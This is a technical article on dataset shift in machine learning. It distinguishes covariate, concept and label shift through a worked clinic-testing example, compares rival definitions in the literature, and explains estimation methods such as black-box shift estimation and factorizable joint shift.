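# Covariate shift and concept shift: which detection methods notice a change of meaning

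## Dataset shift and its standard types

Dataset shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data the model is applied to. It can occur when a spam filter trained on last year's mail is used to sort this year's, or when a diagnostic model developed at one hospital is used at another. Textbook methods assume that both sets of data come from the same source. If they don't, the accuracy that a developer measures before release may not hold in use. The two best-known types of dataset shift are covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes, and concept shift, in which the correct labels for the same inputs change.

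A model receives inputs for as long as it is in use, but the correct labels often arrive weeks later, for only a few cases, or never. A change in the mix of inputs therefore shows up in data the operator already has. A change in what the inputs mean can leave those data unchanged while the predictions go wrong. To know which monitoring methods detect a change of meaning, we first need to say precisely what has changed, but researchers have used the same few terms for several different things.

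### The joint distribution and the clinic example

A classifier is a model that takes an input, X, and predicts a label, Y, from a fixed list. The input may be an image, an email or a row of measurements; statisticians call the measurements covariates, and machine-learning researchers mostly call them features. Behind any collection of labelled cases stands a joint distribution, P(X,Y), which gives the probability of each combination of input and label. It splits into factors in two ways:

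P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

P(X) is how often each input occurs, and P(Y|X), "the probability of Y given X", is how likely each label is for a given input. A classifier is trained to estimate P(Y|X), or at least to predict the most likely label for each input. In the other factorisation, P(Y) is how common each label is overall, and P(X|Y) is how often each input occurs within a given label. The choice between the two factorisations is a matter of convenience until the data changes, when a change to only one factor in one factorisation can alter both factors in the other.

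For example, a clinic might use a single test, which reads either high or low, to predict whether a patient is ill. In the training data, 10% of patients are ill. Of the ill, 90% have a high reading, as do 20% of the well. Among 1,000 patients, 90 ill and 180 well people have a high reading, so P(high) = 0.27 and P(ill|high) = 90/270 = 1/3. The other 730 have a low reading and only 10 of them are ill, so P(ill|low) is about 0.014. A model trained on enough of these patients will predict a one-in-three chance of illness for a high reading and a 1.4% chance for a low one.

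Now suppose local doctors start running the same test themselves and send the clinic more patients with high readings. P(high) rises to 0.48. The doctors refer patients based only on the reading, so a patient with a high reading is as likely to be ill as before, and so is a patient with a low one. Illness becomes more common among the clinic's patients, but both of the model's probabilities remain correct. This is covariate shift, in which P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same.

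Suppose instead that the mix of readings stays the same, but the medical authorities widen the definition of the illness to include milder cases. Of every 1,000 patients, 270 still have a high reading, but 180 of them now count as ill, up from 90. P(ill|high) doubles to 2/3, while P(ill|low) stays at 0.014. This is concept shift, a change in P(Y|X), and it is "pure" because P(X) has not changed. The model still estimates a 1/3 probability of illness for patients with high readings. If the clinic gives each patient the more likely label, it should change the label for high readings from well to ill, but it cannot detect this from the readings alone.

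A third standard type is label shift, in which P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, an epidemic can make more people ill without changing the distribution of test results among sick people or among healthy people.

| Probability | Training | Covariate shift | Pure concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| High reading | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Ill, given a high reading | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
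| Ill, given a low reading | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Ill | 0.10 | 0.167 | 0.19 |
| High reading, given ill | 0.90 | 0.957 | 0.947 |
| High reading, given well | 0.20 | 0.384 | 0.111 |

The last three rows belong to the factorisation P(X|Y)P(Y), and both shifts change all of them. A rise in the share of ill patients therefore doesn't point specifically to label shift.

Changes like the clinic's wider definition also occur in real data. In *Dataset Shift*, a lecture for a course on machine learning for healthcare, Sontag uses the onset of diabetes after 2009 as an example and warns that automatically derived labels may change meaning. He also discusses the move from ICD-9 to ICD-10, successive editions of the codes hospitals use to record diagnoses. Outside medicine, a new tax law can change which taxpayers count as compliant. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) describes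 classes defined relative to a frame of reference, such as high earners, since an income that is high in one country may not be high in another.

### Causes first: the definitions of 2009 and 2012

Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues introduced the term "dataset shift" in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009) for any case where the joint distribution of inputs and outputs differs between training and test. Amos Storkey's opening chapter ties each type of shift to an account of what causes what. How much a person smokes now (X) affects whether they will have lung cancer in five years (Y), but not the reverse, so the factorization P(Y|X)P(X) follows the causal order. A public smoking ban changes P(X) but not the risk at any given level of smoking, P(Y|X). Simple spam filters model the opposite order, in which the words of a message (X) depend on whether it is spam (Y). The factorization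 is then P(X|Y)P(Y), and a surge in spam changes P(Y).

Storkey concluded that covariate shift gives no reason to alter a correct model of P(Y|X), since a change in other people's smoking habits doesn't affect the risk of someone whose own habits stay the same. The exception is a model too simple for its task. If a straight line is used to model a curve, the best line depends on which part of the curve the inputs come from. Hidetoshi Shimodaira, who introduced the term "covariate shift" in 2000, therefore proposed giving more weight to training cases that lie where the new inputs are dense. Storkey regarded the gain as computational, because a richer model would fit the whole curve without reweighting. The clinic's model is rich enough because it has a separate probability for each possible reading, so it doesn't need to change when the mix of readings does.

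*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) collected half a dozen rival names for dataset shift, including "changing environments", "contrast mining" and "fracture points". Definitions of covariate shift also contradicted one another. Shimodaira's required only that P(X) change, while two other groups added that P(Y|X) must stay the same. Cieslak and Chawla wrote that covariate shift has occurred when P(Y|X) differs between two times, which nearly everyone else calls concept shift. Bickel and colleagues gave two definitions in the same paper, one allowing the training and test distributions to differ arbitrarily and the other requiring a single P(Y|X) for both.

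To replace all this, Moreno-Torres and colleagues proposed four definitions. They took over from Fawcett and Flach a division of problems by causal direction. In X→Y problems the inputs cause the label, as a card user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud; in Y→X problems the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. With Ptrain for the distribution in training and Puse for the distribution in use, the definitions run:

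- Dataset shift: Ptrain(X,Y) ≠ Puse(X,Y).
- Covariate shift, only in X→Y problems: Ptrain(Y|X) = Puse(Y|X) and Ptrain(X) ≠ Puse(X).
- Prior probability shift (label shift), only in Y→X problems: Ptrain(X|Y) = Puse(X|Y) and Ptrain(Y) ≠ Puse(Y).
- Concept shift: Ptrain(Y|X) ≠ Puse(Y|X) and Ptrain(X) = Puse(X) in X→Y problems; Ptrain(X|Y) ≠ Puse(X|Y) and Ptrain(Y) = Puse(Y) in Y→X problems.

In the remaining cases, both factors change at once. The 2012 paper mentions these cases for completeness but does not study them, on the grounds that they are rarer and so hard "that we currently consider them impossible to solve".

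Two examples with a numerical input show the difference between covariate shift and concept shift. In both, the training inputs come from two bell curves centred on −2 and 2, and the probability of a positive label is 1/(1+exp(−x/0.2)), which rises steeply from near 0 to near 1 as x passes zero. In the first example, covariate shift, the bell curves move to −1 and 1 in use, but the probability of a positive label at each x stays the same. In the second, concept shift, the bell curves don't move, but positive labels now fall in a band around zero, so inputs far above zero, which were almost always positive, become negative. A plot of the inputs alone would look the same before and after the concept shift.

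A later example in the same paper is mislabelled. Each of two classes has its own bell curve, one centred on −1.5 and the other on 1.5, and in use the upper curve moves down to 0.5. Moreno-Torres and colleagues present this as covariate shift with P(Y|X) unchanged, but they also report that the best dividing line between the classes moves. That line depends only on P(Y|X), so P(Y|X) must have changed, which makes this an example of concept shift. If the two classes are equally common and each curve has variance 0.5, for instance, the probability of the upper class at x = 0 rises from 0.5 to about 0.88. The paper's conclusion also misstates prior probability shift, fixing P(Y|X) where the definition fixes P(X|Y). That would make label shift a special case of covariate shift, since the overall frequency of a label cannot change under a fixed P(Y|X) unless P(X) changes too.

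The causal condition also leads to odd classifications. The paper gives medical diagnosis as an example of a Y→X problem, where covariate shift cannot occur by definition. When the doctors sent the clinic more patients with high readings, both P(ill) and P(high|ill) changed. The wider definition of illness also changed both, unless one argues that the new definition refers to the reading itself and so reverses the causal direction. Taken literally, the 2012 scheme puts both events among the rare shifts that are impossible to solve. Yet neither is unusual, and the first needs no solution because the model's probabilities are still right. The paper's treatment of biased sampling supports calling the first event covariate shift, since it says covariate shift can result when selection depends on the input alone. The doctors selected patients by their reading, which they could do whether or not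 the reading caused the illness.

### Two objections

Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, reject the causal condition for a more general reason. In many real tasks, some inputs influence the label, others are effects of it, and others merely share a cause with it, so the problem has no single causal direction. Many learning methods also use only the correlation between inputs and label. This is a convincing objection to a definition, because two clinics whose P(X,Y) match each other both before and after a change give a monitoring method the same data, whatever the causes. Causal knowledge is still useful for predicting what a change will leave intact. Someone who knows that a smoking ban acts on habits has a reason to expect P(Y|X) to stay the same, and that reason can't be derived from the probabilities before the ban alone.

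Instead of the 2012 scheme, they define covariate drift as any change in P(X) and class drift as any change in P(Y|X), and call either one "pure" if the other factor stays the same. The advantage is that both terms can apply at once. If the clinic receives more patients with high readings in the same month that the definition of illness widens, so that P(high) is 0.48 and P(ill|high) is 2/3, both kinds of drift have occurred. Their definitions also distinguish drift by scope. The wider definition of illness changes the label probabilities for high readings but not for low ones, which makes it "subconcept drift". A change that affected every input would be "full-concept drift".

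Another objection from Webb and colleagues is misplaced. In their example, a factory makes two products in equal numbers, and 10% of each are defective. The factory then improves one product and halves its defect rate. That product's share of all defective items falls from one half to one third, so P(X|Y) has changed. Webb and colleagues object that the definition of prior probability shift excludes such a simple case. It does, but the 2012 scheme classifies the case as concept shift, provided that the type of product counts as a cause of the defect. The problem arises because they treat "class drift", "real concept drift" and "prior probability shift" as names for the same thing.

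A workable definition of covariate shift is a change in P(X) that leaves P(Y|X) unchanged, whether or not X causes Y. Concept shift is then any change in P(Y|X), and it is pure when P(X) stays the same.

Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020) raise a separate objection in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data*, where they find no reason to believe that combined shifts are rare. Their counterexample is a movement of all the data in one direction, two units up in their illustration. Replacing a sensor with one that has a different calibration would have this effect. The readings are all higher, so P(X) has changed, and a given reading now indicates a different class, so P(Y|X) has changed as well. If the classes stay in the same proportions, the event also meets the 2012 definition of concept shift for Y→X problems, so its classification depends on which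 factorisation one starts from.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, also say that P(X) and P(Y|X) change together in many applications. The 2012 paper gives no figures to support its claim that such shifts are rare, and the claim is hard to maintain without them because the mechanism described by Souza and colleagues is so ordinary. They are also less worried by the difficulty. In a data stream, a combined shift may happen in small steps that one can follow, or return to a distribution the model has seen before. Pure concept shift worries them more because, without labels, one observes only P(X), which does not change.

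### Names for the same thing, and one name for several

Research on data streams, in which cases arrive one after another and the model may keep learning, developed its own vocabulary. In *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013) explain it with the example of a reader of real-estate news who is looking for a flat, so that articles on dwelling houses are relevant and articles on holiday homes are not. If a new editor brings a new writing style but the same topics stay relevant, the change is called population drift. If a crisis brings more articles on dwelling houses and fewer on holiday homes, the prior probabilities of the classes drift. If the reader buys a house and starts to plan a holiday, the articles stay the same, but those on dwelling houses become irrelevant and those on holiday homes become relevant. This is called real concept drift.

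Virtual drift, the opposite of real drift, has been defined in several ways. Gama and colleagues trace it to Widmer and Kubat, who attributed it to incomplete data rather than to any change in the world. Tsymbal defined it as a change in the data that moves the boundary between the classes, and Delany and colleagues defined it as a drift that does not affect the target concept. Gama and colleagues first describe it as a change in P(X) that leaves P(Y|X) unchanged, then settle on any change in P(X). This last definition is more useful because one can establish such a change from inputs without labels.

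| Term | What changes | Other names | Where the other names appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset shift | The joint distribution | Concept drift, in its wide sense | Webb and colleagues; Lu and colleagues |
| Virtual drift | P(X), whatever happens to the labels | Covariate drift, sampling shift, temporary drift, feature change | Webb and colleagues; Gama and colleagues |
| Covariate shift | P(X) only; label probabilities for each input stay the same | Pure covariate drift, population drift | Webb and colleagues; Moreno-Torres and colleagues |
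| Concept shift | Label probabilities for given inputs | Real drift, class drift, conditional change | Webb and colleagues; Gama and colleagues |
| Label shift | Label frequencies only; inputs within each label stay the same | Prior probability shift, prior shift, change in class distribution | Moreno-Torres and colleagues |

Some of these terms are only loosely equivalent. "Population drift" originally meant any change in the population from which future cases come, which could also change P(Y|X). *Integration of Individual Participant and Aggregate Data Under Dataset Shift* (2026) uses "prior probability shift" as the general term and reserves "label shift" for categorical outcomes.

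*A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) divides virtual drift into "zoom-in" drift, where the inputs concentrate on part of the range already seen, and "expansionary" drift, where they extend beyond it. The clinic's extra patients are an example of zoom-in drift, since all their readings were already in the training data. A new machine that gave a third kind of reading would cause expansionary drift.

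Other usages conflict with the table. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) defines real drift as a change in P(X|Y) and virtual drift as a change in P(X) that leaves P(X|Y) unchanged. Under these definitions, virtual drift is what most others call label shift, and the clinic's covariate shift is real drift because it raises P(high|ill) from 0.90 to 0.957. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (November 2026), an introductory text, describes label shift as a change in the label distribution while the input distribution stays the same. This description fits pure concept shift, because if P(Y) changes and P(X) does not, P(Y|X) must change for some inputs.

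"Semantic shift" is the term most likely to cause confusion. It comes from research on out-of-distribution detection, which tries to recognise inputs that do not belong to what a model learned. There it usually means that new classes appear, although it sounds like a change of meaning. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), a study of image classifiers, defines it as the case where the training and test data have no labels in common. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) defines it through a change in P(Y), again referring to unseen classes. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, uses the term "semantic (label) shift", which is easy to confuse with label shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) places both label shift and concept shift under the semantic heading.

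*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) treats "concept shift" and "semantic shift" as synonyms. It formally defines them as a change in P(Y|X), with or without a change in P(X), but its typical example is a fox shown to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. Webb and colleagues classify this case more clearly as novel class appearance, in which a label has probability zero at one time and a positive probability later. The fox is a new kind of animal, and the classifier has no label for it. In the clinic example, both readings and both labels already existed, and only the link between them has changed. A method that reliably detects foxes may therefore have no power to detect a new definition of illness, even if it is described as detecting semantic shift.

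## Label shift and why inputs alone cannot identify it

Suppose an epidemic raises the share of ill patients at the clinic from 10% to 40%. This is a label shift because the test still gives a high reading for 90% of ill patients and 20% of well ones. Of 1,000 patients, 360 of the 400 who are ill and 120 of the 600 who are well now have a high reading, so P(high) rises from 0.27 to 0.48. Since 360 of those 480 patients are ill, P(ill|high) rises from 1/3 to 0.75. P(ill|low) rises from 0.014 to 40/520, or 0.077.

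Both P(X) and P(Y|X) have changed, so label shift is usually also a concept shift, though not a pure one. The definition of illness has not changed, and doctors would give a patient the same diagnosis now as before the epidemic. A high reading is stronger evidence of illness only because more patients are ill.

P(Y|X) can change even when the definition of each label stays fixed. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) describes a digit recogniser trained on decimal numbers and used on binary ones, and states that P(Y|X) stays the same because the relation between images and digits does. That is true only if every image is unambiguous, since a scrawl that could be a 1 or a 7 in a decimal number must be a 1 in a binary one. The paper correctly adds that label shift generally changes P(Y|X). With two labels, label shift leaves P(Y|X) unchanged only if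 each input determines the label with certainty, in which case it is also a covariate shift.

### Correcting the model's probabilities

An operator who knows the new frequency of illness can correct the old model without retraining it. For a reading x, Bayes' theorem gives

P(ill|x) / P(well|x) = [P(x|ill) / P(x|well)] × [P(ill) / P(well)]

The left side is the odds of illness given the reading. The last factor is the prior odds, the odds before seeing the reading. Label shift doesn't change P(x|ill) or P(x|well), so it multiplies the odds for every reading by the same number, the new prior odds divided by the old ones.

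At the clinic the prior odds of illness go from 1:9 to 2:3, a sixfold increase. This raises the odds of illness given a high reading from 1:2 to 3:1 (probability 0.75), and given a low reading from 1:72 to 1:12 (probability 0.077), matching the counts above. With more than two labels, the operator multiplies each P(y|x) by Puse(y)/Ptrain(y) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, generalises this correction to any dataset shift in which nothing impossible in training becomes possible. Each label then needs a further factor for the change in how often x occurs within that label. These factors all equal 1 under label shift, but otherwise the operator rarely knows them.

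### Black-box shift estimation

Usually the operator doesn't know the new label frequencies either. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia detector trained on X-rays in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. The detector makes mistakes and was trained when pneumonia was rare, so 5% is probably not the true rate.

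Their method, black-box shift estimation, recovers the true rate under three assumptions. P(X|Y) must stay the same, every label that occurs in use must have occurred in training, and the classifier's predictions must depend enough on the true label for the equations below to have a single solution. It works as follows:

1. Split the labelled data in two and train a classifier on one half.
2. Run the classifier on the other half and fill in a confusion matrix C, whose entry C(i,j) is the share of cases with predicted label i and true label j.
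3. Run the same classifier on the new, unlabelled inputs and record μ(i), the share of cases with predicted label i.
4. Solve the linear system Cw = μ. Each w(j) is the new frequency of label j divided by its old frequency.
5. Retrain the classifier, giving each training case the weight of its label.

The system holds because the classifier's prediction depends on the true label only through the input. If ill patients produce the same readings as before, the classifier still flags the same proportion of them.

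At the clinic, a classifier that picks the more likely label is no use for this. Even a high reading meant only a one-in-three chance of illness in training, so it calls everybody well, and one row of its confusion matrix is empty. But the method doesn't need an accurate classifier, and a rule that flags every high reading will do. In the training data, 9% of patients were ill and flagged, 18% well and flagged, 1% ill and not flagged, and 72% well and not flagged. With 48% of new patients flagged, the system is

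0.09 w(ill) + 0.18 w(well) = 0.48

0.01 w(ill) + 0.72 w(well) = 0.52

The solution is w(ill) = 4 and w(well) = 2/3, so the share of ill patients has risen from 10% to 40%. With only two labels, it is quicker to solve directly for q, the new share. The equation 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.48 gives 0.7q = 0.28, so q = 0.4.

The 0.7 is the difference between the test's rates of high readings among ill and well patients, and it determines how much sampling error affects the estimate of q. If the clinic's measured share of high readings is off by 0.01, its estimate of q is off by about 0.014. With a poor test that flagged 55% of the ill and 45% of the well, the same error would move the estimate by 0.1. Lipton and colleagues prove a general version, a bound on the squared error of the weights that grows as 1/σ², where σ is the smallest singular value of C and measures how close the matrix is to having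 no inverse. The bound is roughly inversely proportional to the numbers of labelled and unlabelled cases.

After submitting the paper, the researchers learned that epidemiologists had published the estimator in 1966 to correct for errors in screening tests. The paper added error bounds and evidence that the estimator works on inputs as complex as images. In one experiment, the researchers removed half the fives from a training set of handwritten digits. Comparing predicted labels detected the difference more often than a leading statistical test on the images themselves.

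The same comparison can be used to detect label shift. If the three assumptions hold, the frequencies of the predicted labels change if and only if those of the true labels do. The predicted frequencies may also change under covariate shift or a concept shift that affects the inputs, but they do not change when the clinic widens its definition of illness. P(high) stays at 0.27, so the equation gives q = 0.10, although 19% of patients now count as ill.

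### Two explanations for the same readings

The estimate of 40% depends on the assumption of label shift. The clinic also observed a P(high) of 0.48 when local doctors sent it more patients with high readings, but in that case only 16.7% of patients were ill. The clinic should also respond differently in the two cases, because a patient with a high reading is probably ill in the epidemic but probably well after the change in referrals. The readings are identical, so no analysis of them can show which figure is right. If the clinic diagnosed 20 of the patients with high readings by other means, it would expect to find about 15 ill in the epidemic and about 7 after the change in referrals.

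Unlabelled inputs can sometimes rule out label shift. Whatever the share of ill patients, label shift can only produce a P(high) between 0.2 and 0.9. If 95% of readings were high, the equation would give q = 1.07, which is impossible. For complex inputs, Lipton and colleagues suggest a similar check: reweight the training cases by the estimated w and see whether they then resemble the new inputs. Covariate shift cannot be tested this way. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, notes that it can reproduce any new input distribution within the support of the training data (the inputs that had positive probability in training), by reweighting the inputs and keeping the old P(Y|X). So even when the new inputs are consistent with label shift, covariate shift fits them at least as well.

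The usual way to choose between the two assumptions is by causal direction. Tasche recommends models designed for covariate shift if the inputs cause the label, and models designed for label shift otherwise. Lipton and colleagues likewise defend assuming label shift in medical diagnosis on the grounds that diseases cause symptoms. This is a reasonable default, but it gives the wrong answer for the clinic's referrals, which were a covariate shift even though illness causes high readings. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* proves that biased selection produces covariate shift if and only if, among cases with the same input, selection does not depend on the label. The operator therefore needs to know what changed the data as well as which variable causes the other. A hidden factor that influences both the inputs and the label can make both assumptions false.

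### Models that allow both shifts at once

An epidemic and a change in referrals could also happen together. In 2021 He and colleagues proposed a model for such cases, factorizable joint shift, in which

Puse(x,y) = u(x) v(y) Ptrain(x,y)

Here u is a factor that depends only on the input, and v is a factor that depends only on the label. Under covariate shift v is constant, and under label shift u is constant. This was attractive because an algorithm might work out the right mixture of the two from unlabelled inputs, so nobody would have to choose between them in advance.

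Tasche showed in 2022 that this is impossible without further assumptions. With two labels, and provided no input settles the label with certainty, every label frequency strictly between 0 and 1 is compatible with the same new inputs. Four of the possibilities for the clinic are:

| What happened | High reading | Ill | Ill, given a high reading | Ill, given a low reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More referrals of patients with high readings | 0.48 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.014 |
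| Illness rises to 25%, then more such referrals | 0.48 | 0.309 | 0.600 | 0.040 |
| Illness rises to 40% | 0.48 | 0.400 | 0.750 | 0.077 |
| Illness rises to 70%, then fewer such referrals | 0.48 | 0.556 | 0.913 | 0.226 |

The last row lies outside the range between the two pure accounts, so the clinic can't even treat 16.7% and 40% as lower and upper limits. The algorithm by He et al. tended to settle on covariate shift. Tasche finds this unsurprising because the version for unlabelled data averages over the training P(Y|X), and so appears to assume from the start that P(Y|X) stays the same.

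Factorizable joint shift also covers fewer changes than it seems to. In the clinic's training data, the odds of illness are 36 times as high for a high reading as for a low one (1:2 against 1:72). Multiplying by u(x) and v(y) cannot change that ratio, which is 36 in every row of the table. The wider definition of illness raised it to 144. No combination of epidemics and referrals can do that, so a method built on this model rules out the change of definition by assumption.

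Later work has made the model easier to interpret without removing the ambiguity. Building on a result by Dong and colleagues, Tasche shows that every factorizable joint shift amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift, or the reverse, and extends this from categories to numerical labels. He also gives an iterative algorithm for finding the label shift that best approximates the new inputs. If the algorithm converges suitably, a covariate shift can account for any remaining difference. The combination then fits the inputs exactly, so an exact fit is weak evidence that this combination occurred.

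Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, propose a better restriction, which they call sparse joint shift. The labels and a few of the inputs can change together in any way, but the distribution of the remaining inputs, given the label and those few inputs, must stay the same. Chen et al. prove that unlabelled inputs then determine the new joint distribution, subject to a condition much like the one on the confusion matrix. Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, expects that condition to usually hold for a reasonably accurate classifier. His version of the estimator divides the data into groups, such as age bands, and solves the confusion-matrix equations separately in each.

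Suppose half of the clinic's training patients were over 60, and 10% of each age group were ill. The test flags 95% of the ill and 30% of the well among older patients, and 85% and 10% among younger ones, so the clinic-wide averages are 90% and 20%. Then the share of patients over 60 rises to 80%, while illness stays at 10% in both groups. P(high) rises to 0.327. The equation for the whole clinic gives (0.327 − 0.2)/0.7, or 18% ill. Separate equations give (0.365 − 0.3)/0.65 for older patients and (0.175 − 0.1)/0.75 for younger ones, both equal to the correct 10%.

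Tasche points out that this also gives a way to check for label shift. If label shift holds, the grouped and ungrouped estimates should agree for any choice of groups, apart from sampling error. Here the estimates, 18% and 10%, disagree. Tasche calls choosing the groups an open problem when theory doesn't suggest any. If the test's behaviour also changed within an age group, the grouped estimate would be wrong too, and the readings might not reveal it.

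### Estimates made under the wrong assumption

González and colleagues measured what a wrong assumption costs. They trained logistic regression, a standard classifier, on 5,000 Amazon reviews of books and electronics to separate positive from negative ones. They then estimated the share of positive reviews in samples of 500 under several simulated shifts. Three of their six methods are enough to show the pattern:

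- Averaging takes the mean of the classifier's probabilities over the new sample. This is correct under covariate shift if the probabilities are. At the clinic it gives 16.7%.
- Adjusted averaging corrects that mean for the probabilities the classifier typically gives to truly positive and truly negative cases. It is black-box shift estimation with probabilities in place of predicted labels, and at the clinic it gives 40%.
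- SLD, named after its inventors Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, corrects each probability by the prior odds, averages the results to get new prior odds, and repeats. At the clinic the estimate goes from 10% to 16.7%, 24.0% and 30.2%, and eventually settles at 40%.

The table gives the mean absolute error in the estimated share of positive reviews. Each range covers the two opposite directions of the shift.

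| Simulated change | Averaging | Adjusted averaging | SLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of positive reviews changes by 0.5 (label shift) | 0.160–0.162 | 0.036–0.042 | 0.024–0.029 |
| Trained on one product category, used on the other; half of reviews positive in both | 0.055–0.065 | 0.087–0.109 | 0.115–0.200 |
| Share of books changes by 0.5; positive reviews rise from 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.108–0.113 | 0.022–0.032 | 0.022–0.031 |

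SLD was the best method overall under label shift but among the worst after a complete change of product category. In the category experiment, the true share of positive reviews had not changed, but SLD interpreted unfamiliar wording as evidence that one label had become more common, and its estimates were wrong by up to 20 percentage points. Averaging had the opposite problem, underestimating the change when the labels really had shifted.

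González and colleagues conclude from the last row that averaging is advisable under covariate shift only if the label frequencies are unlikely to change much. The experiment doesn't support this. They raised the share of positive reviews by drawing more positive and fewer negative reviews within each category, which changed P(Y|X), the probability that a given review is positive. The simulated event was therefore a mixture of label shift and a change of category. When extra referrals raise the illness rate at the clinic from 10% to 16.7%, the label frequencies change considerably, but averaging is still exactly right.

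In another experiment, closer to what an operator might meet, they changed only the number of positive book reviews and kept the proportions among all other reviews the same. This made the typical positive review a different kind of text. The methods that adjust for label shift got worse, while those that make no adjustment got better by luck. For example, when positive reviews became rarer, the unadjusted methods still overestimated how common they were. But most of the remaining positive reviews were of electronics, which the classifier more often mistook for negative, so the two errors partly cancelled.

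They also changed how many stars a review needed to count as positive. Each of the five star ratings made up a fifth of the texts, so moving the threshold by one star changed the true share of positive reviews by 0.2. The texts themselves stayed the same, so they provided no basis for a method that used only the texts to change its estimate. All six methods got worse as the threshold moved further. When the researchers combined a new threshold with a label shift, however, averaging sometimes appeared to improve. It had been underestimating the share of positive reviews, and the classifier still counted three-star reviews as positive under the old definition, which happened to push the estimate back up.

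## Where the distinction depends on the description of the inputs

The definitions of covariate shift and concept shift both refer to P(Y|X), where X is whatever the operator records about each case. If the operator records more or less, the same event can count as a different type of shift. The definitions also require P(Y|X) to have a value for every input, but it has none for inputs that never occurred in training.

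### Hidden variables

Suppose the chance of illness after a high reading is 20% for young patients and 60% for old ones. Of the clinic's 270 patients with high readings, 180 are young and 90 are old, so 36 + 54 = 90 of them are ill and P(ill|high) is 1/3, as before. Then a retirement home opens nearby. The clinic still sees 270 high readings per 1,000 patients, but 180 now come from old patients and 90 from young ones. Of these 270 patients, 108 + 18 = 126 are ill, so P(ill|high) rises to 0.47.

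If the clinic records age, each input is a reading together with an age. The mix of inputs has changed but the chance of illness for each input has not, so this is covariate shift, and a model trained on both variables still gives the right probabilities. If the clinic records only the reading, this is pure concept shift, because the mix of inputs is the same as before but P(ill|high) has risen from 0.33 to 0.47. A model trained on readings alone now underestimates the chance of illness for a high reading. The clinic could detect the change without any diagnoses by counting patients by age and reading, but it needs the ages because the mix of readings has not changed.

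Recording age can also have the opposite effect. If the chance of illness after a high reading rose to 40% among the young and fell to 20% among the old while the mix of ages stayed the same, P(ill|high) would still be 1/3. A clinic that recorded only readings would find no shift, while one that also recorded age would find a concept shift.

Widmer and Kubat (1996), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, called an unrecorded variable of this kind a hidden context. The rules for predicting the weather, for example, depend on the season. In a practical application, they used a program that learned which computers in a cluster were overloaded. The right answer depended on the kind of work a computer was doing, such as how often it used the disk, but the program received only the lengths of the processor and disk queues. When the kind of work changed, the correct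 label for the same queue lengths changed too. Widmer and Kubat describe this as concept drift, although a program that also received the kind of work as an input could have treated it as a change in the inputs.

Their FLORA programs adapt without identifying the hidden variable. They learn from a window of recent labelled cases and shorten it by 20% when accuracy is low and falling, or when their rules suddenly need many more conditions to cover the same cases. One version, FLORA3, also stores old rules and tries them again when it detects a possible change. In a test that cycled through three contexts, it usually recovered faster than the version without a store once the contexts began to repeat. But it typically stored between four and seven sets of rules for the three contexts. A program can therefore detect from labels that a relation has changed without identifying the hidden variable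 or even how many values it has.

If the operator can work out what is missing, recording it may take less work than learning a new relation. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict who has a job, deliberately leaving education out of the inputs. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, so people with the same recorded inputs had different chances of employment in the two states. Adding education and retraining, still only on data from West Virginia, raised the accuracy in Maryland to 70%. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* (2020) gives a medical example, in which a model that predicts heart disease from features such as obesity is then used on recent smokers at a rehabilitation centre. If smoking is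 the only unrecorded variable whose distribution differs, recording it turns the problem into covariate shift.

Sometimes the missing variable is just whether a value was recorded. Suppose the clinic's software enters "low" whenever a patient skips the test, and patients skip it at random. If nobody skips it, 1.4% of patients with a recorded low are ill. If half skip it, the figure is 6.4%, because half of the patients who would have had a high reading are now recorded as low. Recording skipped tests as "not taken" removes the problem, because 1.4% of patients with a low reading and 10% of those without a test are ill, however many skip it. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (2022) proves the general result that a change in how often values are missing becomes covariate shift once the inputs include markers for missing values, provided that whether a value is missing depends at most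 on other inputs that are always recorded.

### Which details can the operator drop?

Simplifying the inputs can turn a covariate shift into a concept shift. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) proves that simplification is safe for every new distribution within the training support only if the simplified inputs are sufficient, meaning that they give the same label probabilities as the full inputs. The clinic can safely drop age only if age doesn't change the probability of illness once the reading is known. Otherwise, dropping age may still do no harm under a particular change, such as a rise in patients of all kinds in equal proportion.

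Even dividing the readings into high and low may fail this test. In Tasche's example, each input is a number and 30% of the training cases are positive. The numbers follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1, centred on 1.5 for positive cases and 0 for negative ones. The new inputs are centred on 2.5, but the chance of a positive label for each number stays the same. If an operator calls every number above 1 "high", the share of positives among the high cases rises from 65% to about 83%, because the high cases now lie further above the cut-off. Tasche shows that no cut-off avoids the problem in this example. Label shift is more robust, because if P(X|Y) stays the same for the full inputs, it also stays the same for any simplified version of them.

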